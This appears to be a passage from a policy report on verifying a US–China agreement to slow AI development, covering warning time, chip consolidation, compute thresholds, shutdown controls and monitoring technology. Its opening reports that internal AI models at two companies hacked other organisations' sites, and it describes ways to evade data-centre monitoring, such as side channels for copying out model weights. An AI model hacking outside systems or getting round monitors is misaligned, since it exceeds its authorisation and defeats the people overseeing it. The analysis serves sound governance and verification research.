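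A leader that fears losing control of AI has a different reason to cooperate, because being first is worth little if it can't control what it has built. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that in July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic also called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, months after arguing for keeping the American lead.

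Game theorists disagree about whether this fear would be enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes even harder when the game includes powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike, but it could become possible when the game includes risks that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI.

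*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, countries may race even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them, because coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these incentives unchanged. A pause with good monitoring and a credible response could change the incentives by making a cheater less likely to finish first, but that again depends on having enough warning.

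Fear of a race can also weaken the response to cheating. In a version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous and the leader's threat to race would become believable, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. When the risk is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the benefit of avoiding a race is so much smaller that the agreement fails almost immediately.

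A leader may also give warning because it fears an attack. If a response takes longer than a breach, it can work only if it begins before the breach. China could be too slow to respond to an open American repudiation, so it might feel pressure to strike while it still could. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Karl Mueller's worry that fear of being disarmed could provoke a first strike. The leader could reduce the pressure to strike by making a breakout slower and easier to see.

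*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario of this kind. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The United States agrees to slow down and accepts most of the monitoring. In return for giving China this warning, it avoids a war that might become nuclear.

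Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities. Regular warning would shorten that period or make it less confusing. But the weaker side could conclude from an alert that its last chance to attack had come. Warning is more likely to keep the peace if it arrives while the weaker side still has other ways to respond.

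### Critics who think relative power would defeat the deal

Even with perfect verification, the two governments would still have to agree on who should be ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI does not resolve this. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

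Other critics make the same point. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes one commentator who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never accept a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another expects China to refuse to stay behind and the United States to insist on staying ahead.

A calculation shows when these positions leave room for a deal. Suppose the winner of a race gets everything, a catastrophe leaves nothing for anyone, and an agreement avoids the catastrophe and lets the two countries divide the benefits. If a race has a 20% risk of catastrophe and both sides think the United States has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the United States expects to get 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the benefits by racing, and China expects 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Both do better under an agreement that gives each more than that, and they can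 bargain over the remaining 20%.

Now suppose China thinks its own chance of winning is 50%. It will want at least 40% of the benefits, and the United States will still want 64%, so no division can satisfy both. A deal becomes possible only if the risk of catastrophe is at least 23%. If China insists on half the benefits whatever its chances, the United States will agree only if it puts the risk at 37.5% or more. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two governments could both fear a race and still find no deal that both prefer to racing.

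Gan largely avoids this problem by assuming that the agreement leaves each country with the share of control it would have had after surviving a race. A leader with a larger share then gains more from cooperating, the opposite of Daley's result. The follower gains less, so it becomes the harder side to keep in the agreement. If the leader would get 60% of the control instead of 50%, the agreement can last only 2.9 months.

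Plan A would change those shares by narrowing the American lead in both chips and algorithms. Davidson worries that if the deal then collapsed, China's industrial strength could make it the dominant power, and would prefer a version that kept the balance closer to today's. But that version would give China less reason to sign the deal or stay in it.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* accepts that a mutually acceptable deal would be hard to find, but argues that many agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them. The leader could also ask for something in return for warning, such as a larger share of the economic benefits. Such a bargain is easier to imagine at signing than ten years later, when the country that made the concession may no longer need what it received.

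Friedman favours starting with smaller steps, including mutual notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. The leader would have to give up much less. These steps might build enough trust for a stronger agreement, but they would not slow an open American repudiation or give China a way to stop one.

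## Designing verification to fit the time available

An agreement that fails the warning-time condition can gain time by slowing a breach, detecting it sooner, or settling the response in advance. A month gained by any of these adds a month to the margin, but their drawbacks differ greatly, and some measures work against only one kind of breach. For example, faster detection hardly helps against an open repudiation, and a cap on declared chips does little to slow a covert project.

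### Making a breach slower

Chip consolidation means moving AI chips into a limited number of monitored sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with a very strict version. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones through the supply chain.

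Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, although this would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, even if those are a small share of the total. They also expect voluntary registration to fail because each country would assume the other was holding chips back.

Consolidation slows a covert project by leaving it fewer chips. In the earlier reconstruction, cutting the hidden stock from 3 million H100-equivalents to 500,000 increased the time a breach would take from 8 years to 31. Consolidation does much less to slow a country that openly repudiates the agreement, because its government can seize the monitored sites on its own territory. Slowing that kind of breach requires capping the total number of chips. In the extreme case, governments would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes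 them, and a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild before it could break out. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling because they want to preserve the use of today's AI systems.

Capping AI at a lower capability level slows both kinds of breach. In the earlier example, both took about five times as long when the cap was four doublings short of full automation rather than at full automation. But a lower cap also means going without whatever better AI would have provided in the meantime, such as new medicines.

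Limiting AI capability also requires limiting research, because better algorithms make models more capable even when training compute is capped. The draft treaty would ban research towards more capable general AI but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research.

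### What delaying one input achieves

A recent delay at Anthropic suggests that restricting one input may achieve little. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

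Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that pretraining is delayed. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use six more weeks of discoveries when pretraining starts.

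Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable AI system to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the same model.

| Restriction | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
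| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
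| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies again to every new model. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of takeoff, so they aren't independent evidence for one another.

A permanent ban on large pretraining runs would do more than a six-week delay, because developers could not start the runs later and catch up. But they could still run experiments, improve existing models and use AIs as researchers. Lifland prefers a cap on the total compute that companies use for AI research and development. In an agreement, this cap would also help by covering the kinds of work a cheater would otherwise switch to.

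### Getting the alert earlier

Continuous monitoring can catch a training run that periodic inspections would miss. Suppose inspectors visit a declared site every 91 days and always recognise a prohibited run if they arrive during one. A 58-day run would still fall between visits 36% of the time. Monthly visits would always catch it, but perhaps not until day 30. A system that reported every day would leave at least 57 days to stop the run.

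Such a system has to account for all of a site's computation. One method is to estimate the total from power meters, then rerun samples of the declared work on trusted chips to check that it used as much computation as the operator claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several other methods.

The accounting would have to be very precise. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the meter readings differ from the declared work by 10%, the gap could contain a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold. Even a 1% gap could contain a run of 10^24 FLOP. Monitors would therefore need other evidence, such as records of network traffic, to tell an error from a breach.

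Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They could notice things that meters can't detect, such as a sudden jump in the ability of an unreleased model. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to admit them, and Lifland agrees.

METR's staff detected faster progress at Anthropic, but their assessment took eleven weeks, longer than the 58-day training run. Evaluators stationed permanently at a company could probably raise an alarm faster than visitors writing a full report. But these evaluators would provide warning under a treaty only if they could contact the other government without permission from the company or its home government, and any company with valuable secrets would find that hard to accept.

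### Agreeing the response beforehand

Governments facing a breach have often spent most of their time deciding what to do, so deciding in advance could save much of it. Daley wants the parties to agree on what counts as a significant breach, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and a series of consequences, which could start with extra inspections and escalate to suspending access to each other's markets. If this cut the decision from the 35 days in the Iran deal's complaints procedure to five (an illustrative figure), it would save a month.

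The drawback is that a government commits itself to act on evidence it may later doubt. Because many alarms could be false, the automatic steps should be reversible.

Plan A's shutdown controls would act faster. In one version, chips run only while they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. How quickly they stop depends on how long each message remains valid. If messages last one day, the chips stop within a day of the rival withholding the next one. If messages last 30 days, a cheater that had just received one could complete about half of a 58-day run. But if messages last only a very short time, a broken cable or a software fault could interrupt every service that depends on the chips.

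A rival could also use the controls for blackmail. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. In a two-country agreement, requiring both to approve would let the cheater block enforcement. A third country could cast the deciding vote if both sides trusted one.

### Three designs compared

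The draft treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, Plan A would let it improve under a shared ceiling, and Daley's regime would set no ceiling and require only warning. The earlier example, in which breakout means having software 100 times as efficient as the other side's, allows a rough comparison of the three.

The permitted levels in the table are assumptions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. An agreement that froze capability in late 2026 might therefore hold it about two years, or four doublings, short of that point. The open-breach case uses the leading company's 20 million H100-equivalents unless the table gives another number.

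| Design | Permitted capability | Open breach | Covert breach with 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Four doublings short of full automation | 26 months | 14 years |
| Plan A at the start | Two doublings short | 16 months | 9 years |
| Plan A once the ceiling reaches full automation | Full automation | 5 months, or 6 to 38 days with 100 times as many chips | 3 years |
| Daley's regime | No limit | Lawful if the developer gives notice | No fixed time, because there is no ceiling to start from |

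The draft treaty gives the most time. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Both DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) exceed the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. They also want to stop AI development before AI can automate it, because after that point governments would have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

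If governments took four months to respond to an open breach, they would still have 22 months to spare under the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout might be too quick if the chips still exist, but they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. However, enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, which took years against Iran, so governments would keep the 22-month margin only if they moved to stronger measures much sooner than they did with Iran.

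The treaty also has to last much longer than the others. It would stay in force until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, which might take decades. A covert project that needed 14 years could finish before then. The research ban would help, because such a project would have no new public discoveries to copy. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and useful AI capabilities, might leak sensitive information, and could help authoritarian governments by centralising AI and tracking researchers. They still prefer it because they think racing to superintelligence would be riskier overall.

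Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, trades some warning time for more of AI's benefits. The two countries audit each other's data centres and jointly raise the limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans, then use those systems to work on alignment. In his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that going too slowly is dangerous too, because the deal may collapse, a covert project may succeed, or better algorithms may let a university train a dangerous system. There is recent precedent for an arms agreement ending, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.

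Plan A also addresses the risk that one country could slowly become dominant through faster industrial growth. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 150% a year while the other grew 100%, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor.

Plan A's weakness is that its ceiling on AI capabilities reaches full automation when chips are plentiful. With a hundred times as many chips, the open breach shrinks from 5 months to 38 days if extra chips help as little as Forethought assumes, or to 6 days if they help as much as the AI Futures Project estimates. A four-month response would be far too late in either case. At that stage, Plan A meets the warning-time condition only if the shutdown controls work within days and the other side is willing to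 use them, which Forethought's Tom Davidson doubts.

Daley's regime relies on advance notice and monitoring of large training runs. Companies would keep tamper-resistant records. A technical body run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. If developers had to give notice 30 days (an illustrative figure) before starting a 58-day run, the other side would learn of the model 88 days before it was finished. It could use that time to strengthen its cyber defences or speed up its own research.

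Neither side would have to stop anything under this regime, so the two governments could agree to it with less trust. But a leader could gain a decisive advantage without breaking the agreement. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, the leader's software became a hundred times as efficient as the follower's in the sixth month after full automation. New capabilities can also come from inference, with no large training run to declare. Daley accepts that the regime would monitor a warning sign and not capability itself.

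Daley's regime would be useful on its own to a government that mainly fears surprise. A government that fears permanent defeat would also need limits, but could still start with notice and monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### How limits age

A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then keeping permitted capability constant for t years means lowering the threshold to

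original threshold ÷ g^t.

If g is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must fall to 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^23, after three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^20 |

Threefold remains a reasonable central estimate. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study of past progress, and it matches the 2026 central figure from Cunningham and colleagues. The other two rows use the low and high cases from Cunningham and colleagues. The true rate would depend on the agreement too, since a research ban should slow it and a large AI research force could speed it up.

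As a compute threshold ages, hidden sites become harder to find because they need fewer chips and less power to achieve the same result. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot when nobody is hiding it, takes 29 days to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. If training efficiency tripled every year, 370 H100-equivalents could achieve the same result in the same time after three years. If computing power per watt also rose 1.6-fold a year, the site's power demand would fall from 10 megawatts to about 90 kilowatts.

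The draft treaty bans training runs above a threshold a hundred times higher than its monitoring threshold. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run just under the monitoring threshold could match the smallest runs banned today after a little over four years. If the treaty's research ban cut the gains to 1.5-fold a year, this would take about eleven years. Efficiency gains would also affect the 16-chip allowance. A cluster of that size needs about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but after three years of threefold gains it could match the results of that run in 67 days.

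Negotiators could write a yearly reduction in the compute limit into the agreement. This would be safer than requiring both governments to approve each cut, because either could then keep the old limit by refusing. But a fixed schedule could fall behind after a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2. A schedule based on threefold yearly gains would take almost two years to catch up with an advance of that size, so the agreement would also need a way to lower the limit in an emergency.

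Each reduction in the compute threshold brings more people under the rules. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for each H100, a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about $1.7 million. If training efficiency tripled each year, an equally capable model would cost about $21,000 to train after four years, which many universities and small companies could afford. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for such training. They are unsure whether monitoring home computers would be possible, and think it would be wrong to try.

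### Assurance against secrecy

Any check that reassures one country may also help it spy on the other. In early 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might learn other military secrets. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

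Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical finding. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and five were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A government would still have to judge whether 55% is enough.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit uncertainty about how easily a state could cheat. Engineers knew that a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal, but not how easily a state could carry one out. Critics of the test ban assumed that it was easy, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a decisive objection. Daley expects the same dispute over the size of secret training run that monitors must be able to detect, and over how reliably and how soon they must detect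 it.

Data centres are harder to inspect safely than missile silos, because the same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking whether a run stayed under a threshold might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, or how a company organised its research. This risk grows as analysis improves, so a government has to consider what a rival might learn from today's records with the AI systems available in ten years.

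Fears of spying and cheating can reinforce each other. A government worried about spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics on the other side then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing monitoring to reveal whether a country complied and as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before such a system was used, a technical body would test how much it leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole agreement against a determined state.

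The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that partly achieves this. Confidential data never leaves the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form, and the system discloses only what both sides have agreed in advance. It would work with existing AI chips and, in principle, use parts already on sale.

Frequent reports might reveal when a company runs its largest experiments, even if each report contains only "compliant" or "not compliant." Monthly reports would reveal less than daily ones, but could add a month to detection time. If breakout takes years, the parties can easily tolerate that delay to protect secrets. If it takes three months, they would have to accept frequent reports or shorten another part of the process.

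Filtering also can't resolve an ambiguous alarm, because investigators need the details it hides. Routine checks could therefore disclose very little, and inspectors could look more closely only when conditions agreed beforehand are met. Daley suggests that both countries test the technology together before their negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did this with technology for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and an AI version would have to move much faster.

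### How ready the technology is

Most of the technology for checking how chips are used is not ready for a treaty. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers building this technology. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent kinds of check, three of which rely on people.

| Check | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
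| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | People reveal a breach, or spies find one | Can start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain and trusted computers are needed |
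| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of what they do | Some basic features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |

Baker and colleagues identified many ways of evading the checks, among other problems, and found plausible solutions to all of them. But they expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based methods until researchers have made substantial progress and tested the equipment against attack.

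Chips might bypass a network tap by sending data through radio, sound or signals in power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that metal enclosures, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections could probably limit this to a few thousand bits a second in a guarded building, at a small fraction of the cost of the chips. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about a century. The conclusion comes from three weeks of research, so engineers would still have to show that it holds in a real data centre.

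An agreement could start before these tools exist, but it would be more disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre is switched off. The new tools are needed to let it run again while assuring the other side that it does only permitted work.

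In August 2026 IFP called for an American consortium to develop verification technology, with test sites, prize competitions and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposed that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Such measures would be useful even without an agreement, because they would also help a government check on domestic companies.

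Alexander's summary and *Verification for International AI Governance* estimate that the monitoring technology is one to a few years away. If the companies' forecasts of full automation by 2028 are right, it may not be ready until breakout is already becoming much faster. If efficiency also triples each year, a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have to fall to about 10^24 after two years to cover the same capabilities.

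### A checklist for a proposed regime

A negotiator could put these questions to any proposal:

1. How long would a breach take for each country, both openly and in secret, if AI progressed at the fastest plausible pace?
2. Can monitors detect nine in ten secret breaches early enough to leave time for a full response?
3. Would the alert come before the cheater could finish training a prohibited model and copy it?
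4. Can the other side respond without the cheater's consent, and would it still be willing to do so when the time came?
5. How will the limits tighten as algorithms improve, and can one country block the change?
6. What could the monitors learn besides whether the country complied?
7. Which of the necessary tools work today, and what will happen at the data centres until the rest do?
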